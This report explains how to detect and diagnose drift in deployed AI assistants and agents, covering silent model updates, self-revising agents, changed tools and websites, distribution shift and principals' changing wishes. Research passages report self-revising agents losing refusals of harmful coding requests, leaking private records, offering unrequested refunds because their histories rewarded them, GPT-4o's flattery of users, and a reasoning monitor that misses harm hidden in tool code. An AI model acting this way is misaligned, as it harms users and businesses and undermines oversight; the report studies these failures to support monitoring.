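Before a model outputs a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. A change to the weights usually moves these numbers slightly, even if the model still picks the same word. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities. They fluctuate even between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with others. The method therefore averages several requests from each period and calculates

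D = the average, over all the tokens i, of |a_i(new) − a_i(old)|,

where a_i is the mean log probability of token i. To find out whether D is larger than chance would produce, the software pools the old and new requests, splits them at random into two groups and calculates D again. It does this many times. If hardly any random split gives a value as large as the real one, something has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered copies of five open models. With ten requests to the original model and ten to the altered copy, the method could detect one step of fine-tuning on a single example, or the removal of about a thousandth of the weights. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer samples of text and $332 for one that repeats 100 algebra questions. All three methods struggled to detect LoRA, a common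 form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model, because it changes the model so little.

The researchers then monitored 189 addresses where ten providers served models. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, although one of them said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms.

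A correct alarm doesn't show that the model's behaviour got worse, because an improvement or a new type of chip can also set it off. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. The alarm can also miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter, and a bug that affects 2% of requests would barely change the averages. The retailer should run its frozen questions after an alarm, and occasionally when there is no alarm.

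Many customers can't use the method because their provider doesn't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

### Instructions, memory and skills

Instructions are the easiest part to check because the operator can compare two versions of a text file. On three occasions in 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with a modified system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). Chauvin and colleagues note that the developer's side blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

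Comparing files helps less when an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, rewrites its own instructions and notes as it works, because dozens of lines will have changed, most of them for good reasons. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 task sequences to find out when such changes do harm. In the first half of each sequence, a simulated personal assistant does ordinary tasks and may revise either its operating instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills. The researchers then stop the revisions and test whether the assistant carries a useful habit into a situation where it is unsafe. For example, gathering every available record helps a user prepare for a medical appointment, but sending the same records to an employer violates the user's privacy. A second assistant that uses the same model but never revises itself takes the same tests for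 comparison.

Across three models, the self-revising assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the unrevised assistants paired with them failed none. An automated search rewrote each test up to five times, looking for versions that the revised assistant failed and the unrevised one passed. The zero is therefore largely a result of how the researchers chose the tests, and neither figure estimates how common such failures are.

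It is fairer to compare the assistants on all 3,435 versions the search tried. The self-revising assistants failed on 1,105 (32%) and the others on 833 (24%). Only the self-revising assistant failed on 514 versions, and only the unrevised one failed on 242. So self-revision did make failures more frequent on these tests. But a search for versions where only the unrevised assistant failed could have collected a set of tests that made self-revision look like a safety measure.

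In the selected tests, changes to tools and skills led to failure most often, in 56% of cases, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One assistant created a tool that removed private details only when asked, instead of by default. A new rule to "always" do something could override an older safety instruction, and a revised memory could lose the note of when information applied.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used existing safety benchmarks for much of their work, so the result didn't depend on a search for failures. They had a coding agent work through three rounds of software problems and keep notes on strategies. With the notes in its context, the agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights hadn't changed. Safety also declined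 when models changed their own weights by training on tasks they had generated. The decline was gradual in the two models that the researchers tested every ten steps.

Das and colleagues object that this kind of before-and-after comparison doesn't show that self-revision caused the failures, rather than chance or something else. A fall of 45 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Another cause is more plausible, since a long block of text about coding might make a model less likely to refuse, regardless of what the text says. A team that finds such a fall in its own agent can check this by replacing the notes with irrelevant text of the same length.

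Shao and colleagues also describe a customer-service agent that begins offering refunds to people who haven't asked for them, because its records show that refunds go with good ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases with histories of this sort, in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models took the action that the history had rewarded, against the interests of the user or the business. Because the researchers wrote the histories for this purpose, the 60% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. If the retailer's judge also gives higher scores to replies that offer refunds, the agent's score would rise while this was going on.

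Long contexts can change an agent within a single task, and ambiguous instructions are sometimes part of the cause. When GPT-5-mini inherited a weaker model's drift in the stock-trading simulation of *Inherited Goal Drift*, it didn't fully return to the goal of maximising profit under the original instructions. It returned to that goal consistently once the instructions stated that it had to use the whole budget, including the shares it already held. The clearer wording made little difference for most of the other models, so ambiguity explains only part of the effect. The effect also depended on the setting, as most models recovered easily from the weaker model's mistakes in a second simulation, where they ranked emergency-room patients.

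### Remedies and their costs

Pinning a version is the easiest precaution. It stops the provider's next release from reaching customers untested, but the serving software can still change, and the pin lasts only until the provider retires the model. The pinned version also keeps its existing faults. The retailer should log the model name returned with each response, and should test again after a changed name, a redirect or a retirement notice.

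Rolling back is the quickest repair if the old version still exists. OpenAI did this within days in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. The retailer can restore its own instructions, tools and fine-tuned weights, but it can't undo a provider's silent update unless the provider still offers an older version. A rollback also removes any improvements the update made, so it makes sense to restore only the part that caused the problem. If the fault is in how the provider serves the model, there may be nothing to restore. The retailer can then send the provider dated examples of the problem, test another model on the frozen questions, and use that model in the meantime.

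Resetting an agent's memory removes good lessons along with bad ones. In tests by Das and colleagues, self-revision raised the share of tasks the assistants completed from 35.7% to 47.2%, and a full reset would have erased that gain. But one model completed 12.5 percentage points fewer tasks after revising its tools and skills, so a reset would have made it both safer and more useful.

Reviewing the memory preserves more of what the agent has learned but takes longer. A reviewer can start with rules worded to apply "always" or to "all future" tasks, and with any code the agent wrote. If nothing stands out, the retailer can remove half the notes and test again, then repeat with whichever half contains the problem. With 64 notes and one harmful note among them, this takes six rounds. The search can fail if two notes do harm only in combination.

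Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning before an answer goes out. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the harm that came from tools and skills, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code. A review of memory should therefore include running the tools.

Retraining takes the most resources of any remedy and is the least predictable. It requires good examples, computing time and access to the weights or to a provider's fine-tuning service. It can also disturb behaviour that was fine before, as training on sound medical advice did in Kaplan's experiments. A retrained assistant therefore needs the full comparison with its predecessor, including on subjects unrelated to the repair.

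Testing after every update is cheap by comparison. Putting 545 questions to two versions produces 1,090 answers. Even at ten times the price Li paid per judgement, scoring them would cost about $17, plus the assistant's own charges. Paying someone to read the answers that changed and decide whether they are worse costs more.

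## Checking whether the environment has changed

To test the environment, the retailer keeps the assistant and the judge fixed and changes only the situations. It compares

M(S₁, E₀, V₁) with M(S₁, E₁, V₁).

The two scores needed to check the environment are already available. The system test gives the July assistant's score on January's questions, and July's recorded mean is 0.71. If the assistant scores 0.74 on January's questions, the change in situations since January accounts for a fall of 0.03.

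That gap doesn't show what happened in the world. There are three possibilities:

- The mix of situations changed. More customers now ask about missing parcels.
- The correct answer changed for the same visible input, as happened with the "tracking says delivered" message when the courier collapsed.
- The world responds differently to the same action. The courier's website returns a page in a new layout, or a trading agent places its usual order and gets a worse price because its competitors react faster.

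To check whether the mix of conversations has changed, the retailer sorts a sample from each month into the same categories and compares the shares. To check whether the correct answers have changed, it asks someone who knows the current facts to write new answers to messages from January, without seeing the old ones. If the answers differ, the retailer then has to check whether the managers still want the same thing, because a new policy can also change the correct answers.

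To check whether outside tools respond differently, the retailer can repeat the assistant's recorded requests and compare the new responses with the recorded ones. It should repeat only requests that read information, since repeating a refund would pay the customer twice. This method can be very reliable when the environment hasn't changed. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, repeated 11,702 recorded commands in rebuilt copies of the original software environment, and 99.99% gave the same return code. Responses from live websites vary more, so the retailer should expect details such as delivery dates to change and look for new formats or meanings.

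Stored reference answers for live websites can also go out of date. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that worked on 100 public tasks on live websites. For 13 tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and another 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with every reference answer.

### A claims agent whose work got harder

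Suppose an insurer's claims-handling agent succeeds on 90% of simple claims and 60% of complex ones. Over a year, complex claims rise from 20% to 50% of the total, and success on them falls to 50%. The agent and the standard for success stay the same. Overall success was

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84,

and is now

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

To find the effect of the mix, we apply the old success rates to the new mix:

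0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

So the change in mix accounts for 0.84 − 0.75 = 0.09 of the fall. The other 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05 comes from lower success on complex claims.

We could also have changed the success rate first. With the old mix, lower success on complex claims brings the total down to only 0.82, which leaves 0.12 for the mix. A lower success rate does more damage when complex claims are common, so the order matters. (Shapley attribution, which a later section explains, averages over the possible orders.)

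The split also depends on the categories. Suppose that "complex" covers two types of claim, and that the agent has always succeeded on 70% of the undisputed ones and 50% of the disputed ones. A year ago, half of the complex claims were disputed, so its overall success rate on complex claims was 60%. Now all of them are disputed, and the rate has fallen to 50% entirely because the mix changed.

| Categories | Fall due to the mix | Fall due to lower success within categories |
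|---|---|---|
| All claims together | 0 | 0.14 |
| Simple and complex | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Simple, complex undisputed, complex disputed | 0.14 | 0 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, so a drop in success within a category may always come from a change in the mix of claims inside it. Finer categories help until they contain too few claims to measure. The insurer should define them by what it knows when a claim arrives. If staff label a claim "complex" because the agent got it wrong, a rise in failures will look like a rise in complex claims. The insurer also has to sort claims from both periods by the same rule, because if an employee starts calling more claims complex, the mix will appear to change even if the claims haven't.

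*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a statistical test for any hidden subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases and has lost more than 5 points of accuracy. It also tests whether changed inputs or changed outcomes caused the loss. One trial compared a classifier's accuracy on online comments that mention women with that on other comments. The test found evidence that different inputs caused a loss (p = 0.00 after rounding) but none that different outcomes did (p = 0.83). For text, someone must first specify the concepts that might define a subgroup.

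### Comparing performance on what both periods share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) proposed a more general method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They compare a model's old and new performance only on situations that occur in both periods, because we can't tell whether a model has got worse at handling a situation that didn't occur before.

Let p(x) be how common situation x was in the old period and q(x) how common it is now. The shared distribution is

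s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is large only when x is reasonably common in both. The method then moves from the old score to the new one in three steps. It changes the old mix to the shared mix, replaces the old success rates with the new ones, and changes the shared mix to the new mix.

For the insurer, the shared mix is 68% simple and 32% complex claims. Moving from the old mix to the shared mix lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.805, lower success on complex claims reduces it to 0.773, and moving to the new mix reduces it to 0.70. Lower success on complex claims accounts for about 0.03 of the drop and the change in mix for about 0.11. The estimate of 0.03 lies between the 0.02 obtained with the old mix and the 0.05 obtained with the new one.

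Real situations vary in too many ways to calculate p and q directly, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which period each case came from. With equal numbers of cases from both periods, they weight each case by the estimated probability that it came from the other period. Cases that could easily have come from either period therefore count most.

In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. It was right 70% of the time there but only 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in the relationship between the model's inputs and employment, and about 2 points to the different population. The researchers had deliberately left out education level, which is higher in Maryland. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When the correct answer changes for the same inputs, the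 cause may be a fact missing from those inputs.

The method fails when the old and new situations don't overlap. If no customer in January asked about a bankrupt courier, there is no January performance on such questions to compare with July's. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) explains formally that for inputs that never occurred in the old period, the old data fit any rule for the correct answer, so nobody can estimate how far that rule has changed.

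Two collections of text can easily overlap too little to compare. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) checked for overlap between two collections of emails, using 15,223 messages from each. Classifiers told them apart with an AUC of about 0.98. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier correctly ranks a random pair with one message from each collection, so 0.5 is guessing.) A weighted comparison would have depended mostly on a very small group of emails. Better calibrated probabilities can't fix this, because hardly any messages could plausibly have come from either collection.

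The retailer should therefore examine the classifier before the results. If the classifier separates January from July almost perfectly, it may be using something irrelevant, such as dates, which the retailer can remove. If that doesn't help, the retailer can limit the comparison to topics that occur in both months and report the new topics separately. It can also compare broader descriptions, such as topic and length, but then it has to choose categories again.

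### Agents with changed tools and websites

An agent's tools can change even when its tasks stay the same. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%.

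The researchers then tested 12 models on 201 tasks, first on the original servers and again after three and five rounds of changes. A language model made these changes by following patterns from real updates, with the aim of preserving what the tools did. One AI judge scored all the results from 1 to 10.

GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, drops of 13.7% and 14.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost the same level but fell only from 7.15 to 6.77, so a test on the original servers alone would not have shown which of the three would drop least. Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, but it scored below 4 throughout, and a system that already fails most tasks has little room to get worse.

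Adding tools, merging them and rewriting their descriptions did the most harm, while removing tools made little difference. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the tool's original description, it entered the city names and got every train. The new description included a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between just two stations and missed the rest.

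Some of the decline may come from how Liu and colleagues chose the tasks. They tried the tasks out with agents before including them, which favours the servers the tasks were written for. They also tested 50 real historical versions of servers, and the three models scored 4% to 12% lower on these than on the current versions. This shows that the version affects scores, but it doesn't show that real updates make tasks harder.

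Redesigning a website can have a similar effect. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web, with the content and the 231 goals unchanged. When Qwen-3 VL 8B worked from screenshots with labelled elements, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% depending on the design. When it read the page's code instead, the range was 20.4% to 27.8%. The agents were small, openly available models, so the size of the effect may be different for stronger ones.

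The cause of a failure is easier to find after a small change than after a redesign, which changes many things at once. *WebPageBench* (2026) describes a system that swaps a single control on a page while keeping the instructions and success conditions the same. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaces the names of an agent's actions with synonyms, such as "find" for "search", and rejects the old names. An agent that fails only after the renaming had probably learned to rely on the original names.

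### Why replay is weaker for agents

As in the system test, the main problem with replay is that the customer's next message depends on the assistant's last reply. An agent's tool results also depend on its earlier actions. Suppose January's assistant looked up an order and then asked the courier about it, while July's assistant asks the customer for a photo first. The record contains no reply to that request, so continuing with the recorded conversation would put July's assistant in a situation it would not have reached.

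This complicates the comparison at the start of this section, because M(S₁, E₀, V₁) requires the January environment to respond to the July system's actions. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) offers a partial solution. When the agent's actions match the recorded ones, the test adds the agent's own reasoning to the history. Otherwise, it uses the record. This makes the context more realistic, but the test still can't show what happens after the agent departs from the recorded actions.

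Gonuguntla measured how soon that happens. She stopped agents partway through software-repair tasks, rebuilt the environment as it was at that moment, and let either the same model or a different one continue. When a larger model took over early from a smaller one, only 3% of the remaining recorded steps were still valid. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, 8% were. When the same model continued, the figures were 27% for the smaller model and 74% for the larger one, so even an unchanged agent can soon diverge from its own recorded steps.

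Gonuguntla also used stored runs to predict which tasks the agents would solve after a switch. The predictions missed all three tasks the agents solved and included two they didn't. Five cases are weak evidence, and the two small models solved no more than 3% of tasks on their own. The evidence that the paths diverge is much stronger because it comes from about 900 runs.

The best alternative is a working copy of January's environment, including its order database, its help articles and a simulation of the courier's website, in which July's assistant can act freely. The retailer should run the same assistant there twice as a null test. If the retailer has only transcripts, it shouldn't treat a test of single replies as a score for whole conversations.

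### When "the world changed" is an excuse

The border rule shows where a change happened, but not whether the system should have handled it. A supplier could therefore blame the environment whenever a button moved on a website, even if the system should have handled the change.

One way to judge the excuse that the environment changed is to see whether anyone else copes with the same change. In Ishmam and Marino's study, people completed over 95% of the tasks with every design. The designs on which the agents failed were therefore usable, and a buyer could reasonably expect a better agent.

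*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) reports a case in which the new environment was easier. Agents attempted 180 tasks on GitLab, a website where programmers manage code, first on version 15 and then on versions 16 and 18.9. They stored lessons or routines from earlier tasks in a memory. On the new versions, they either started afresh or used a frozen memory from version 15.

Agents that started afresh did better on the newer versions of GitLab than on the old one. An agent called ReasoningBank completed 90 of the 180 tasks on version 18.9 when it started afresh, but only 70 with its old memory. Judging from the logs, the old notes probably referred to buttons and page positions that had changed. Restoring the old version of GitLab or replacing the notes would have fixed this, but the agent's owner could only replace the notes.

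Changes to outside tools are also too common to count as bad luck. Given how many tools Liu and colleagues found modified or removed, an agent that can't handle a routine update isn't ready for long-term use. The retailer should decide in advance which changes the assistant must handle. These might include a redesigned tracking page but not a courier going out of business. Blaming the environment is sometimes fair, since no agent could have read the 16 websites that were unreachable in the *WebFovea* test.

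### Remedies

If the mix has changed but the old data include the cases that are now common, giving those cases more weight in training may be enough. Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on data with too many people aged 25 or under. Reweighting the same data raised its accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the data contained only people in that age group, there were no older people to give more weight to, but training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. Their method attributed most of the lost accuracy in both experiments to cases that were rare or absent in the old data. That result alone would not have shown whether reweighting could work, so it makes sense to try reweighting before collecting new data.

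If the correct answers have changed, the system needs current information. The usual approach is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the model's context. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests this approach on 1,709 verified changes to clinical guidelines. Models answer with no documents, with only the old guideline, and with the full evidence. The retailer can run the same test with its help articles. If the assistant is right only when it has the new article, retrieval should work. If the old article causes wrong answers, the retailer should remove it. If the assistant is wrong even with the new article, retrieval won't be enough.

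Sometimes the old answer is still the right one. An insurer may have to settle a claim from January under January's terms, even if it changed them in March. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on questions about earlier versions of guidelines as on questions about current versions. The insurer should therefore give the agent the terms that applied on the relevant date.

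If a tool has changed, software can check each request against the tool's current definition. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, renamed tools' input fields, left outdated examples in their descriptions and added similar tools as distractions. If a request named no valid tool or lacked a required field, the model received a list of the errors and could try again. With the changed tools, this raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 58% to 80.5% on one set of 200 tasks and from 71.7% to 81.3% on another set of 300. Simply asking the model again added only one or two points.

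Such a check can't catch a valid but wrong request, or a tool that returns plausible but incorrect data. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. If the courier's website starts listing the month before the day, the assistant may promise delivery on the wrong date. The retailer should occasionally compare a sample of tool responses with another source.

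An agent can also adapt to a new website if it doesn't rely on the details of the old one. El Hattami and colleagues' system stores a plain description of each step alongside the code that performs it. It checks the page before and after each step, and follows the description if the code no longer works. With its old memory, it completed 111 of the 180 tasks on GitLab 18.9, compared with 110 when it started afresh. Varied training can also help. After training on five of the designs in Ishmam and Marino's study, a small Qwen model completed 29.7% of tasks on the sixth, compared with 23.0% without such training and 12.9% after training on only the oldest design.

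Collecting new data and adapting the system take time, and their benefits may not last if people are changing their behaviour in response to the system, as a later section discusses. Until a remedy works, the operator can narrow what the system does or hand some cases to people. The retailer might send every question about missing parcels to its staff until the assistant has access to data on which parcels are in the depot.

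The insurer could do the same with complex claims. If its staff succeed on 80% of them, overall success would rise from 70% to 85%, slightly above where it was a year ago. But staff would have to handle 500 of every 1,000 claims, compared with 200 under the old mix. The agent's success rate would rise to 90% even though the agent hadn't improved, so the insurer should also report the result for all claims.

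## Deciding whether the principals now want something different

The retailer can test its judge, assistant and environment by changing one and holding the others fixed, but this kind of test can't show whether the managers still want what they wanted in January. What they want (U_t in the earlier notation) isn't stored anywhere, so nobody can run the January version on July's conversations. Even the dated statement from January contains only what the managers thought to write down.

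The retailer therefore needs evidence of what people decided, what they do, and what they say when asked. Suppose the head of support is happy with immediate refunds, the finance director wants them stopped, and customers want them more than ever. More data won't settle this disagreement, so someone needs the authority to say which of these wishes is the retailer's policy.

### Why wishes change

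Wishes can change in several ways, and each leaves different evidence:

- Revised instructions or law. Management issues a new refund policy, or a new law gives customers longer to return goods. This is the easiest to establish, because there is usually a dated document.
- Changed circumstances. A supplier starts charging for returns, so a refund that used to be cheap is now expensive. The cause is in the world, but the assistant needs a new policy as well as new facts.
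- Reflection. A manager reads fifty refund conversations and concludes that the rule she approved is unfair to honest customers. The evidence is her reasons, and whether she still holds them next month.
- Shifting norms. Customers gradually come to expect an assistant to offer them a human. Nobody announces this, so it shows up in surveys and complaints.
- New principals. Another company buys the retailer. The target may change even though no individual has changed their mind.

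People may also want something different because of the AI itself, which a later section discusses.

The managers may have wanted the same thing all along and written it down badly at first. If they were already reversing the assistant's refunds by hand in January, they already wanted what they wrote into the April policy. The retailer should then correct the January labels, because they were wrong from the start. If the managers changed their minds in April, the January labels were correct when they were made.

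The other possibility is noise, because people often reverse a verdict without having changed their minds.

### How often people reverse a moral choice

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured such reversals over periods of up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including child dependants, expected years of life gained, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. The same six cases appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new random order each time so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

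The study's first measure, *response stability*, applies to one person and one repeated case:

RS = times the person gave their most common answer / times they saw the case.

Someone who saw a case ten times and chose the same patient eight times has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people gave a different answer from their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight features.

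Two answers from the same person to the same question will disagree more often than these figures suggest. If each answer departs at random from the person's usual one with probability p, the two differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 11% when p is 0.06 and 32% when p is 0.20. So a manager who reverses a third of her January verdicts on the hardest conversations may not have changed her mind.

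The second measure, *model stability*, concerns the rule behind a person's choices. For each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the person's choices from the eight features. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 new pairs of patients:

MS = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

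If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Model stability declined slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation of −0.12).

The researchers split participants at the median on both measures. Most were either stable on both (147 people) or unstable on both (153), but 49 gave steady answers while their models shifted, and 55 did the reverse. AI models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both than for those stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a model trained on everyone's choices together.

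Noise, rather than a failure to account for changed values, could produce much of the pattern in these gaps. Random answers are hard to predict, and two models fitted to 60 noisy choices each will disagree even if the person's values stay the same. The growth in errors over time is better evidence of real change. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors grew with the number of choices since training in three of four tests, although tiredness could partly explain this.

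The choices also can't show whether a person thought about a change. Participants with steady answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been tired and looking for shortcuts, or may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should probably ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but both would produce the same choices. The Arena votes had a similar limit. The study's participants were also members of the public making hypothetical decisions, so doctors might be steadier. Two weeks is also too short to see norms shift.

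Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, a report on a large American social survey, note that researchers repeat a question either to estimate measurement error or to measure true change. A single repeat can't do both, so the retailer should ask its managers about the same conversations in January, in July, and again a week later. If they reverse 15% of their verdicts within a week and 17% over six months, there is little to explain. If the figures are 15% and 35%, something has probably changed, and the next step is to ask the managers why.

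### Real change, a new scale or a new concept

Researchers who studied organisations had a similar problem with the questionnaires that staff filled in before and after a training programme. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager divided changes in such ratings into three types, which Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, define as follows:

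- *Alpha change* is real change. The behaviour is different, while the rater's scale and understanding of the question are the same.
- *Beta change* is a recalibrated scale. The rater gives a 3 to behaviour that she used to give a 2.
- *Gamma change* is a redefined concept. After a course on leadership, "peer leadership" may mean something else to her.

Later research on health questionnaires uses the term "response shift" for a change in what a person's answers mean. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* lists recalibration and reconceptualisation, which match beta and gamma change. It adds reprioritisation, where parts of a concept become more or less important. For example, a patient may start to judge her quality of life less by how far she can walk and more by time with her family. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative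 studies, found that reprioritisation and reconceptualisation commonly occur together.

Alpha change corresponds to a change in the system or its environment. Beta change is evaluator drift, because the rater wants the same behaviour but scores it differently. Gamma change and reprioritisation are target drift if the rater is a principal and stands by the new view, but evaluator drift if the rater is only applying somebody else's standard. For example, a support manager who starts to reject every reply without an apology has redefined "acceptable", but the retailer's target stays the same until someone with authority agrees with her.

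The most useful question for telling whether the manager's rating scale has changed or she now wants something different is "What should the assistant have done instead?" If she would still send the same reply and can't name a better one, only her scale has changed. If she describes a different reply, she may want something new.

Bedeian and colleagues proposed a statistical test instead. Raters score both how things are and how they would like them to be. Better conditions shouldn't change the ideal scores, so a shift in those suggests that the scale has moved. For each rater, the method fits

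later ideal = a + b × earlier ideal,

then uses the same formula to convert the earlier scores for actual conditions. If a is −0.5 and b is 1, an earlier score of 4 becomes 3.5, and a later score of 3.5 means that nothing has really changed. If the two sets of ideal scores are only weakly correlated, the rater may have redefined the concepts.

This is risky when the aim is to detect target drift. A manager who wants less of everything on the form will also lower all her ideal scores, and the formula would correct for her new wishes as if they were a fault in her scale. Terborg (1982), in *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, concluded that the technique can cause serious problems of interpretation. Shifted ideal scores are a good reason to interview the manager, but the retailer shouldn't correct her ratings automatically.

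Another approach is the *then-test*, in which people judge the past again by their present standard. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces it to a 1979 study of a programme meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they said the programme was beneficial. The researchers suspected the participants' standards had changed.

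*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rated his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he decides that the earlier pain was really a 6. By his present standard, his pain has improved by one point, and the other two points of the three-point drop come from recalibration. The patient has to judge his earlier pain from memory, but the retailer can show its managers the original conversations.

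### A user who rejects last year's answers

Suppose an accountant uses an AI assistant to draft replies to clients' tax questions. She now rejects many drafts and complains that the assistant has got worse. Her firm shows her 60 drafts from last year with the dates removed. She accepted 45 of them then and rejected 15. Now she rejects 18 of the 45 and accepts 3 of the 15, so she has reversed 21 verdicts, or 35%. When the firm repeats the exercise a week later, she reverses only 6.

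The sample has to include drafts she rejected last year. If the firm had shown her only the accepted ones, every random reversal would have been a rejection, and she would have seemed stricter even if her standards hadn't changed.

The old drafts have not changed, so a change in the assistant can't explain the 18 new rejections, though it may still contribute to her complaint about recent drafts. The firm should ask her what was wrong with each of the 18 and what the assistant should have written.

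| Her comments on the old drafts | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| She would still send them but no longer thinks they deserve full marks | A recalibrated scale (evaluator drift) | Adjust for her stricter scoring and leave the assistant alone |
| They need a link to official guidance, because clients have started to check | New priorities (target drift) | Decide whether to adopt the new requirement |
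| They were always too long, and she used to shorten them before sending | An old wish that nobody wrote down | Correct the instructions and the old labels |
| She gives different reasons for the same draft a week apart | Noise | Collect more answers before changing anything |

People can invent reasons after the fact, so the firm should check her reasons against her behaviour. If she says she wants links, the firm can show her pairs of drafts that differ only in whether they include a link. If she says the drafts were always too long, the firm can compare last year's drafts with the emails she sent to see whether she shortened them.

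Even if her wishes have clearly changed, the firm's may not have. For example, a partner may refuse to allow links to official guidance because they might encourage clients to do without an accountant.

### Which wishes should the system follow?

On one view, the system should keep to fixed written instructions. People can read them, test the system against them and plan around them, and nobody can change them by complaining loudly. The main objection is that the instructions lock in the norms of the time when they were written.

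Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this problem mathematically. Each person has values V, and their AI assistant keeps a record M of those values, which it updates at each step:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t).

If a person's values change at a steady rate, the record eventually lags them by 1/λ steps. The lag is ten steps when λ is 0.1, and when λ is zero the record never changes, like a fixed instruction. In the model, people keep trusting an assistant that agrees with them even when both have fallen behind changes in society. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that more adaptive systems may reduce the risk of lock-in. However, the model assumes that each state of society has one set of values that suits it best, so it can show the harm of falling behind but not which changes in values are good.

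A second position is to follow whatever people want now. This avoids lock-in and leaves people in charge of their own affairs. But a current preference may be noise, or something the person will regret tomorrow. OpenAI addressed this in its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email. Under that passage, the model may help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

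A harder case is a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model checks first, then places the order if the user explicitly overrides the earlier request. Thezvi objects that people should be able to make commitments that are harder to override. Both wishes are the user's, so the principle that the system should do what the user wants doesn't settle which one to follow.

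The third position is to follow only revisions that the principals have considered and authorised. This filters out noise and still allows norms to change, but it is slow, and the people who approve revisions may not represent everyone affected. They can also dismiss anyone who disagrees by saying that person's view is not "considered". It is also not obvious that a person's latest considered view should always take priority. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people whose values change should give weight to their past, present and expected future values, though someone would still have to choose the weights.

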